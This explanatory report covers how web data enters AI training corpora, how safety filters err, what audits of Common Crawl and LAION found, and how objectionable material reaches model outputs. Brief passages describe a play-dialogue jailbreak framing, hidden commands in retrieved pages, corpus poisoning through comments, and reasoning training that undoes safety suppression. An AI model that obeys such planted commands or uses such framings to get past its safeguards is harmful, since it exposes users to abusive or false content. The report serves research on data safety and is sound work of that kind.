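# Why it is hard to filter the outputs of generative AI trained on public web content

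## How web pages become training data, and where filters can act

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known kind. A model gets its abilities from a corpus, the text or images its developer trains it on, and a large part of that corpus usually comes from the public web. The web contains encyclopedias, repair manuals and physics lectures, but also racial abuse, pornography, pictures of killings and invented news. A model trained on all of this can produce more of each kind.

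Developers try to keep objectionable material out of a model's outputs at two points. Before training, they remove some material from the corpus. Afterwards, they train the model to decline certain requests, and many also run separate software that checks its answers. Both steps let some objectionable material through and block some acceptable material.

Objectionable material here means text or images that a stated policy would keep from users, such as hate speech, sexual content, graphic violence or harmful falsehoods. What counts as objectionable depends heavily on the policy, since a surgeon's description of a shrapnel wound suits a medical course but may not suit an app for ten-year-olds.

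### From web page to corpus

A thread on a small home-repair forum might contain a very good explanation of how to bleed a radiator and, in the fourth reply, an ethnic slur.

The thread enters the pipeline when a crawler reaches it. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of pages. Some developers run their own crawlers (OpenAI's is called GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot). Many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit updates regularly. According to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), more than 80% of the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl.

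The crawler saves HTML, the code a browser uses to display a page. An extraction program then removes menus, advertisements and footers and keeps the main text. The forum thread becomes a single document containing both the radiator advice and the slur, and most of the later steps keep or drop whole documents.

The developer then removes duplicates. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each document's text. Identical texts give identical hashes, so the developer can keep one copy and discard the rest. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, where this step alone cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. A looser comparison afterwards finds pages that differ only in a date or a byline. Deduplication also helps somewhat with safety, because a model is more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times.

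Language selection relies on a classifier, a program that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, here "English". *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a public corpus made from Common Crawl, sets the cut-off at 0.65, a score that about 40% of documents reach. The order of the steps varies between developers. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) removes listed spam and adult sites before it removes duplicates, while CuraWeb's removes them afterwards. But the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines is largely the same, as *FLUX* (2026) observes.

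Selecting for quality is one of the steps that remove the most text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model that anyone can download, reports how much text was left after each step. Reflection began with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion documents after removing exact duplicates. The English documents contained 100.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion. Simple rules, starting with document length and average word length, left 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion, or about one in fifteen of the original English tokens.

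Reflection chose its rules by a measure that it calls filter efficiency:

efficiency = (mean quality of the text kept − mean quality of all the text) ÷ share of the text removed

A language model scored a sample of documents for quality from 0 to 4. A rule that raised the mean score from 2.0 to 2.3 by removing a fifth of the text would have an efficiency of 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The formula has no separate term for harm, so a fluent, well-organised racist essay can score well unless the scoring instructions penalise harmful content. Reflection was aware of this problem, at least in testing, since the small set of hard cases for its quality classifier included well-written documents on taboo subjects. Mistakes near the top of the ranking also have a larger effect, because the training schedule repeats the highest-ranked English pages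 up to about twice.

Most captured pages never reach a finished corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls held 36 pages from one such maze, and a search of the more than 443 million FineWeb documents made from those crawls found one of them. Its text included the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. The words are English, so the score was correct, but the filter doesn't measure whether text makes sense or is hateful.

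### How filters decide, and how they err

So the radiator thread may well pass every step so far. Whether the slur counts against it depends on what kind of safety filter comes next.

The crudest filter is a blocklist of words, which removes any document containing a listed term. It would remove the thread and a newspaper article on the history of the slur, but keep an abusive post whose writer had replaced one letter of the slur with a digit. A blocklist can also hold web addresses. CuraWeb's address list, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed about 2.3 billion of the 41.4 billion documents that remained after deduplication. It would keep the thread, because the list would not include a home-repair forum. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes simple filters of these two types as the usual practice and as removing only a small amount of harmful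 content.

A safety classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless documents. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, illustrates the method with a quality classifier. The developer supplies Wikipedia entries as good examples and spam emails as bad ones, and the program learns to score new text by its resemblance to each. The web pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a dedicated classifier of this sort for material that the developer's policy prohibits. Image classifiers, such as Google's ShieldGemma 2, follow the same principle. The synthetic images in ShieldGemma 2's training data covered dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content. These categories leave out, for example, a hateful cartoon that is none of these things.

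Selecting text for quality can unintentionally filter out some harmful content. A classifier that favours educational text will rank a textbook chapter above a forum quarrel, and corpora selected this way tend to be less toxic. However, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* notes that they still contain harmful examples.

Each of these filters can miss objectionable items or raise false alarms by blocking or removing acceptable ones. Lowering a classifier's cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the filter stops more slurs but also more newspaper articles about slurs. Some false alarms are hard to foresee. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of documents that its safety classifier had marked as severely harmful. Most were benign, and the typical errors included chemical safety data sheets, source code and WHOIS records, which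 show who registered a web address. Quality rules also produce false alarms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calculates that a commonly used set of them would have discarded 80 to 88% of the mathematics, code and science text from the web that Reflection had judged worth keeping.

A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the radiator thread and let the slur into the corpus, or drop the thread and lose the best explanation on the page.

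### What developers disclose about their filters

Developers describe this part of their work briefly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI says it filtered the crawled material "for quality and safety". Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it finds only files that somebody has already identified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

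Reflection's report gives token counts for each quality step but only a paragraph to safety filtering. The company says it filtered out sexual and similar "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal data. It plans to use detection tailored to individual harms in future training. None of the three developers states in these accounts how much text its safety filters removed or how often they erred, so readers cannot tell how much objectionable material went into training. Evidence on that has to come from independent audits of public corpora, which do find such material after filtering.

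### What pretraining optimises

Whatever the filters leave goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A language model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −log₂(probability given to the actual next token)

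The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for a probability of 1/8. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Reflection reports the result for Beam in bits per byte, which is the total penalty in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

A model gets the lowest possible average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose a phrase about an ethnic group occurs many times in the corpus, and an insult follows it in 3 cases out of 100. A model that gives the insult a probability of 3% has an average loss of about 0.19 bits for predicting whether the insult comes next. A model that gives it 0.1% has an average loss of about 0.30 bits, and training will push it back towards 3%. The loss doesn't measure truth or decency, so the model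 is trained to predict an insult in the corpus in the same way as a fact, such as the boiling point of water.

Real corpora rarely repeat a phrase that neatly, so the model has to generalise. It learns how abusive arguments run, how conspiracy stories explain away evidence, and which stereotypes go with which names, and it can then write new sentences in those styles. It does not do so constantly, because a base model (one that has only been pretrained) continues whatever text it receives. It tends to produce more textbook when given the opening of a textbook, and more hostility when given the opening of a hostile thread.

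Image generators learn in a similar way. In one common method, the training program adds noise to a captioned picture and trains the model to remove the noise. The score measures how closely the model's output matches the training data, and a violent picture counts the same as any other.

### From a request to an answer

Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model answers, including what it declines to produce. For Beam, Reflection gave a model its written safety policy together with a request and collected several candidate answers. A second model removed answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer sounded like a recital of the policy. Reflection then trained on these examples without the policy text, so that the model would have to apply the principles without being shown them.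 A further round of training rewarded refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Developers usually place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before a user's question. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the version of that model offered to programmers has a fixed opening that restates xAI's safety policy, and separate input filters check for abuse. If the question concerns recent events, the software may then look up web pages and give them to the model, which is called retrieval. If the developer has installed an output filter, it checks the model's answer before the user sees it.

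These outer layers can matter as much as the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so Fable can block a virology request that Mythos, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users, answers. Anthropic also says that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses because it has chosen a wide safety margin. Another developer might accept more misses in that domain to reduce false alarms.

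Output filters work only where the developer runs the model. Once people can download the weights, whoever runs the model can leave the filter out, so Altemir Marinas and colleagues regard examining the training data as the primary defence for open models.

### Four sources of an objectionable output

An objectionable answer can come from the training data, pages fetched by retrieval, the developer's instructions or policy, or the user's request. Later sections distinguish among these sources to judge which failures are due to the training data.

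Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the victims of a recent bombing were paid actors. The claim may come from the training data, if the data contained that claim or many like it. Comparing dates helps narrow down the source. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's training data, so the data cannot contain a false story about a bombing in October 2026, although the model may well have learned the pattern of such stories.

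The chatbot may instead have fetched a page making the claim and summarised it accurately. Even a perfectly clean training corpus would not have prevented that. Fetched pages can also contain hidden commands for the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for these attacks separately from tests for attacks by the user.

The developer may be responsible, through a system prompt that tells the model to be provocative or a policy that permits what others would forbid. System prompts have measurable effects. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Policy can also differ by user. OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content and several other subjects to users it believes are under 18, so a paragraph that is acceptable for a parent may be objectionable for their child.

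Finally, the user may have asked for the false claim, either openly or with an adversarial prompt, which is a request written to get objectionable output from a model. One old method is to ask for the claim as dialogue for a play.

A false output usually has more than one source. When a user asks for a conspiracy post, the request prompts the falsehood, but the result is convincing because the model learned the genre from its training corpus. The practical way to separate the sources is to change one thing at a time, by asking the question plainly, turning retrieval off, and replacing the system prompt with a neutral one. If the falsehood persists through all these changes, that suggests it came from training, and testing the base model can help show whether the source was the corpus or post-training. Outsiders can seldom run all these tests, since most commercial developers do not release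 their base models and many do not let users change the system prompt.

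## What audits of web training data have found

Researchers usually audit a training corpus by running a detector over a sample and reporting the unsafe share, the fraction of items that the detector marks as objectionable. The detector may be a list of words, a classifier, or a large language model with written instructions. Published figures range from about 0.3% for a set of image captions to 83% for a collection of Chinese text. Both the corpora and what the auditors counted differ a lot.

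### Hate speech and pornography in Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano's *What's in the Box?* (2021) is an early audit of a sample from a late 2020 Common Crawl release, which contained 2.6 billion pages. Their hardware could not handle the full release, so they selected 1% of its files at random. Filtering these by language left 5,835,339 pages.

The audit used three methods to detect hate speech. HateSonar, a fairly simple statistical classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%. A list of hateful terms flagged 6.38% when a page had to contain at least three of the terms, and 17.78% when one was enough.

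The detectors often flagged different pages, even though the first three figures are close. The word list found racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages but gave no error rates, so it is hard to tell whether each detector missed a lot of hate speech or wrongly flagged a lot of pages.

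The only check for sexual content was a word list taken from adult websites. At least one of its terms appeared on 2.36% of pages, and ten or more appeared on 0.73%.

They also tested a common quality filter, which scores a page by how well a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, can predict it. The filter worked well against pornography. Among the third of pages with the best scores, 0.08% had ten or more sexual terms, compared with 1.98% in the worst third. It did almost nothing to filter out hate speech. DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of pages in the best third and 5.66% in the worst.

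### The LAION image sets

Image generators learn from captioned images. LAION, a German non-profit, built large public datasets of these from Common Crawl by collecting links to images along with their alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image. Its first large dataset, LAION-400M, had about 414 million entries.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched the captions in LAION-400M for three ordinary words and counted how many of the matching entries also had one of seven sexual terms in the caption or web address. The share was 34.1% for "desi" (a word for South Asian people and things), 28.2% for "latina" and 16.4% for "nun". LAION had estimated that less than 1% of images in the whole dataset were unsafe. Both findings could be true, since pornography may be concentrated in entries containing a few words, many of them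 words for women.

The method was crude, though, because the seven terms included "hot" and "adult", and a plain string search for "hot" also matches "photo". LAION's image classifier had marked 9,327 of the 11,782 flagged "desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. The classifier probably missed some pornography, and the word list probably wrongly flagged many entries. The set certainly contained pornography, because the researchers had seen plenty of it, including rape scenes, when they typed harmless words into a search page for the set.

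*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en, which has about 2.3 billion English entries. A classifier called pysentimiento scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The share of captions scoring above 0.5 in at least one category was 0.298% in the LAION-400M sample and 0.344% in the LAION-2B-en sample.

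That is a relative increase of about 15%. The team reports a more conservative 12%, which compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller set with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. The absolute increase is about one caption in 2,000, but 0.344% of the larger set's 2.3 billion captions is still about eight million. The increase may not be due to the set's size. LAION had also loosened its test of whether a caption fits its picture, lowering the minimum score from 0.30 to 0.28, and the team suggests this as one possible explanation.

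The same audit found that filtering out unsafe images can leave hateful captions in the data. LAION recommended dropping images that its classifier scored at 0.5 or above for unsafe content. Of the captions on the remaining images, 0.24% scored as hateful. Some described sexual violence against women next to an inoffensive picture.

The most serious finding was child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion images, parts of which were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. People had long suspected it was there, but searching for such images is illegal in most places. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for the material without viewing it. He sent links that seemed likely to be illegal to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service for known abuse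 images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. He also used lists of exact hashes and a classifier meant to recognise new abuse images.

404 Media reported the result as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. The true number was almost certainly higher. In an interview published as *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, though developers could have downloaded those images earlier. His "gut feeling" was that the real total could be two to five times what he had found.

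LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion entries (LAION, 2024). It had compared its entries with more than 16 million hashes from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 Thiel had found. If LAION had removed only those matches, anyone could have identified the illegal links by comparing the two versions, so it also deleted millions of other entries.

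LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but that bound covers only images the organisations already knew about. The hashes were also exact hashes, which stop matching if somebody crops or resizes the picture. LAION concluded that current filters "alone are not reliable enough" and advised others to use hash lists as well. Thiel said in the interview that LAION could have removed every known image if it had consulted a child safety organisation while building the set. Withdrawing the set did not affect the models that people had already trained and were sharing.

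### Text audits since 2025

Word lists cannot tell a page that promotes self-harm from one that helps people to stop. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to separate the two. They called a page "toxic" if it promoted harm and "topical" if it only discussed a harmful subject, as a news report or a suicide prevention leaflet would. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, following their written instructions, labelled a million pages each from Common Crawl and from two filtered corpora made from it, C4 and FineWeb. The study covers only English. These are the shares of toxic pages:

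| Corpus | Hate and violence | Ideological harm | Sexual | Illegal activities | Self-inflicted harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

FineWeb's total share of toxic pages is nearly as high as raw Common Crawl's, although its filters have more than halved the sexual share. FineWeb has higher shares of ideological harm (which includes misinformation and conspiracy theories) and self-inflicted harm (which includes extreme dieting) than the raw crawl. One likely reason is that quality filters remove shopping pages and keep prose, including prose that praises starvation diets. Topical pages, which discuss harmful subjects acceptably, are also more common in the filtered datasets, making up 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb, compared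 with 3.4% of Common Crawl. Removing every FineWeb page on these subjects would therefore discard almost three acceptable pages for each toxic one.

Mendu and colleagues checked their detector on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. Of the pages it marked as toxic, 87% were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic ones. It found only 61% of the pages with hate and violence, partly because it had trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, found 51% of the toxic pages.

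A sample is little help in finding out whether a particular slur or false claim occurs anywhere in a corpus, so Altemir Marinas and colleagues made a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2. It covers the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text in a version already filtered for a Swiss language model. They looked up every entry in a dictionary of slurs and insults. A phrase search found on average about 7,600 documents in German, 7,600 in French, 5,900 in Italian and 21 in the tiny Swiss German part. Elasticsearch, the software they used, stops counting at 10,000 by default, so the true numbers for common insults may be much higher.

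Many hits were harmless. The top results for "halt die Fresse", a rude German way of saying "shut up", included a translation page and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. In a separate English corpus, selected for educational value, a search for "vaccines cause autism" returned some pages that argued for the claim and others that refuted it. An index like this can show where a phrase appears, but somebody still has to read the pages to judge whether they are harmful. The study does not report what share of the pages is unsafe.

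The highest figures come from *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The team used a tokenizer, a program that splits text into frequently recurring strings, to find the most common strings in each corpus. A Chinese language model then sorted the strings into categories with the help of web search results. The team counted adult content, gambling, online gaming, online video and "anomalous" phrases as pollution.

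Across 11 public corpora, the polluted share ranged from 0.50% to 83.38%. OSCAR, which its makers intend as raw material for others to filter, had the highest share, mostly adult content. In mC4, 25.41% of the data was polluted, nearly all of it with gambling content. Five corpora that relied on Chinese-specific collection, trusted sources or quality filters were each less than 1% polluted. Careful curation evidently removes a great deal of pollution, though some remained in all five.

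Zhang and colleagues also measured the Chinese part of Common Crawl itself, using one crawl from each February. The polluted share was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% again in 2024 and 80% in 2026, when adult content alone made up 69%. These large swings may partly reflect which sites the crawler reached. Few adult or gambling strings lasted from 2021 to 2026, so a blocklist written in one year would miss many of the terms in use a few years later.

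These figures are shares of strings with at least three Chinese characters, so they do not mean that 80% of Chinese web pages are pornographic. Many everyday Chinese words have only one or two characters, and leaving them out raises the figures. Spam sites raise them further by repeating the same long phrases. Some of the "pollution" is also not objectionable in any ordinary sense, such as the phrase "watch online" or the name of the game *Honor of Kings*.

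### How ordinary comments get in

Some objectionable text appears in reader comments on otherwise respectable pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often comments end up in a corpus. They were concerned with deliberate manipulation, but their measurements also apply to everyday comments.

They checked 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. Next they tested whether comments survive text extraction. Working on saved copies, they swapped the existing comments for test comments, and 71.9% of these came through. Finally, they ran pages with their original comments through the filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, and 7.2% passed. Multiplied together:

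0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0018

About 0.18% of crawled pages end up in the corpus with their comments attached. Filtering discards most crawled pages, so these pages would make up more than 0.18% of the finished corpus. By comparison, Wikipedia, which developers generally treat as one of their better sources, supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

Most of those comments are presumably harmless, though the study did not measure how many were harmful. It does show that cases like the radiator thread are fairly ordinary.

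### What audits cannot show

The share of web pages found to be unsafe depends heavily on the detector. In Common Crawl, Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 4 to 6% of pages across their three main measures, while Mendu and colleagues found toxic hate and violence on 0.2%. Mendu and colleagues counted only pages that promote hatred or violence, whereas a word list also counts pages that mention it.

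False alarms matter more than one might expect when objectionable pages are rare. If *s* is the true share, *r* the fraction of objectionable pages that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of acceptable pages that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose 1% of pages are objectionable and the detector catches 80% of them. If it also flags 5% of acceptable pages, the audit will report that 5.75% of pages are objectionable, and most of the flagged pages will be acceptable. If it flags only 1% of acceptable pages, the audit will report 1.79%. Error rates from a test set are not enough to determine how accurate the audit is, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of objectionable pages than the web does.

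Random samples can miss rare content even when they estimate common content well. Thiel's 1,008 validated images made up about one in 5.8 million entries. A random sample of 3.2 million entries, as many as Birhane and colleagues drew from LAION-400M, would have had a 57% chance of containing none of them. Thiel found them because he looked where they were likely to be. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they compared a 0.25% sample with a full corpus. The overall shares barely changed, but the sample missed 23% of the strings.

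The biggest gap in the evidence is that the findings above concern only public data, while most commercial corpora are closed. Thiel told Hendrix that he could do his analysis only because LAION was open about its material, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. This is somewhat unfair to LAION, which published its data and took the blame, while outsiders cannot check companies that publish nothing. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, a standard report card that developers could publish without releasing the text. It would give the spread of safety scores in a corpus and the frequency of harmful phrases per million tokens.

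Researchers can sometimes infer some of what is in an unpublished training corpus from the model's vocabulary, which consists of strings that were frequent in the text used to build it. Zhang and colleagues recount that researchers who examined the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 found that many of its longest Chinese entries were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites. This is good evidence that the data contained such text, but it does not show how much.

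Finding something in a corpus does not prove that it affects what a model produces. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, a longer version of Birhane and colleagues' 2023 audit, compared two image-recognition models of the same design. The one trained on LAION-2B-en labelled 77% of photographs of Black men "criminal", against 14% for the one trained on LAION-400M. But LAION-2B-en had nearly two billion more entries, and the hateful share of its captions was only 0.05 percentage points higher. Isolating the effect of objectionable material requires training models on corpora that differ in that material and as little else as possible.

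## How objectionable training material reaches outputs

A model can produce objectionable outputs in three ways. It can reproduce an item it memorised from its training corpus, imitate the patterns that usually follow a given kind of prompt, or combine harmless elements into something objectionable. Deleting every copy of an item from the corpus stops the model from memorising it. Deletion is less effective at preventing imitation, because the model can learn the same pattern from other items, and it may do nothing to stop the model from combining harmless elements.

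### Reproducing a memorised item

A model is more likely to memorise a racist joke that people have pasted into thousands of forums than a reply containing a slur that was posted only once. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how much repetition matters by training pairs of language models on the same English web text. One model in each pair also received book passages, invented biographies and other texts, some of them up to 256 times.

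The models memorised less from a corpus of 500 billion tokens than from one of 100 billion with the same number of copies of a text, so memorisation depended on how often the text occurred relative to the size of the corpus. Larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions. A model that received the extra texts only in the first quarter of its training had not retained them at the end. The texts were not chosen for being objectionable, but the training loss is computed the same way for a racist joke as for any other text, so these factors should also affect whether a model memorises the joke.

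Exact reproduction doesn't by itself prove memorisation, because a capable model can often guess how a sentence ends. To distinguish memorisation from guessing, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after that data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text.

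The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of passages it could not have memorised, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04% respectively. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but long matches were rare.

A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract from it. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. They called a passage memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author, after discarding quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But someone who supplied the preceding words and tried 100,000 times could expect to get only 12.3% of the book word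 for word. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

These tests give the model the opening of the passage researchers are checking for, which few users do. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) instead examined ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review. On average, 8 to 15% of the text produced by 2024 chatbots was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web, though many such strings are stock phrases. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

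Image generators also memorise training data. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion produced copies or near-identical variants of some of its training images.

Memorisation matters most when the harm comes from a specific item, such as someone's home address or an illegal photograph. It probably explains only a small part of the abusive text that language models produce, most of which is new wording in a familiar style.

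### Imitating what usually follows a prompt

A model can learn a style without being able to recite any document written in it. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn both facts and styles from documents they have not memorised verbatim.

What a model imitates depends on the prompt. Suppose a corpus has a million pages, of which 20,000, or 2%, are hostile. Ten thousand of the million pages are about one small religious minority, and 4,000 of these are hostile. The share that matters for a prompt about the minority is

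hostile pages on the subject ÷ all pages on the subject = 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 40%

A base model that matched these frequencies would write a hostile page about 2% of the time without a prompt, but about 40% of the time if the prompt named the minority. On all other subjects, the figure would be 1.6%. An audit that reported an unsafe share of 2% would be accurate, but a member of that minority would learn very little from it about what to expect.

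An imperfect filter also reduces the hostile share by a smaller proportion on the worst subject than it does overall. If a filter removes half of the hostile pages and nothing else, the share in the whole corpus falls from 2% to about 1%. Among pages about the minority, it falls only from 40% to 25%, because 2,000 hostile pages remain alongside 6,000 acceptable ones. Reducing that share to 5% would require removing 92% of the hostile pages on the subject. If the filter also wrongly removed half of the acceptable pages, perhaps because they quote insults to condemn them, the share would be back at 40%.

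Besides its subject, a real prompt gives the model cues such as tone, format and apparent source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the effect of source in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). For the first 90% of training, they put each page's web address in front of its text. When they later had the model write freely after English Wikipedia's address, it produced toxic text several times less often than a model trained without addresses and given none in its prompt. Adding the Wikipedia address to that second model's prompt, with no change to the model or its training data, also made its output less toxic, though by a smaller amount.

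### From RealToxicityPrompts to newer models

*RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), is the best-known early measurement of this behaviour. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave the first half to a language model to continue. They then used Perspective API to score the prompts and continuations for toxicity, defined as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

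The team tested five models, including GPT-3, and generated 25 short continuations for each prompt. With non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one continuation would be toxic ranged from 44% to 60% across the models, and was 50% for GPT-3. With toxic prompts, it ranged from 82% to 90%. Some of the innocuous prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or in a phrase such as "full of", which people online often complete with an obscenity.

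The 50% figure is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts was rated toxic, so the risk in a single attempt was lower. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance per attempt would be about 2.7%. Some prompts are much riskier than others, so the true average must have been somewhat higher. The detector, Perspective, was also imperfect. When the researchers judged a sample of GPT-2's output themselves, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and their judgements correlated only moderately with Perspective's scores. Such tools also tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority.

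Gehman and colleagues also showed that toxic outputs were at least partly due to the training text. They trained one version of GPT-2 further on toxic web documents and another on non-toxic ones. With non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77% for the first version and fell to 23% for the second.

The models of 2020 were base models, while the chatbots people use now have also had post-training. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compares small open models before and after this step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured toxicity probability fell from 20.3% to 2.6% on non-toxic prompts after post-training, and from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic ones. Post-training evidently helps most when the user is not seeking abusive output. These figures are not comparable with those from the 2020 work, which calculated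 toxicity probability differently.

Post-trained models can still produce toxic text when given harder prompts. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a stress test of four post-trained open models with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. Between 34% and 40% of the responses were toxic. All four were small models from 2024 that ran without an output filter, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial chatbots of late 2026.

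Post-training seems to suppress the learned patterns without deleting them, and later training can bring them back. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary post-trained models with versions trained further in step-by-step reasoning, which was not meant to preserve the earlier suppression. The study used toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored only the final answers. With a neutral system prompt, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9% in models trained on written examples of reasoning, and to 31.4% in models trained by reinforcement, which rewards good answers. A system prompt that prohibited toxic content lowered the score of the models trained on written examples only to 40.9%.

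Deleting a few bad documents from the training data may not be enough to prevent toxic outputs. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) traced such outputs to training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much more likely an output would become if training gave a particular document slightly more weight. They scored every document in a billion-token corpus, removed those with the most influence on toxic outputs and retrained a small model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the corpus lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

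Part of the problem was that the method gave high scores to documents full of commas and common words. It also scored whole documents, and a long, mostly harmless document can contain one toxic sentence, as the radiator thread does. Coalson and colleagues got much better results by scoring single tokens and penalising the model for predicting the worst 2% of them, which reduced toxicity by as much as a factor of ten. This suggests that much of what teaches a model to be abusive is scattered in small pieces through otherwise acceptable text.

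### Combining harmless elements

A generative model can produce false outputs even when the training items behind them are all true and harmless. An image generator that has learned a politician's face from campaign photographs and handcuffs from a police supplier's catalogue can produce a picture of an arrest that never happened. A language model can likewise combine a real hospital's name with the style of a news report to describe an air strike that never happened.

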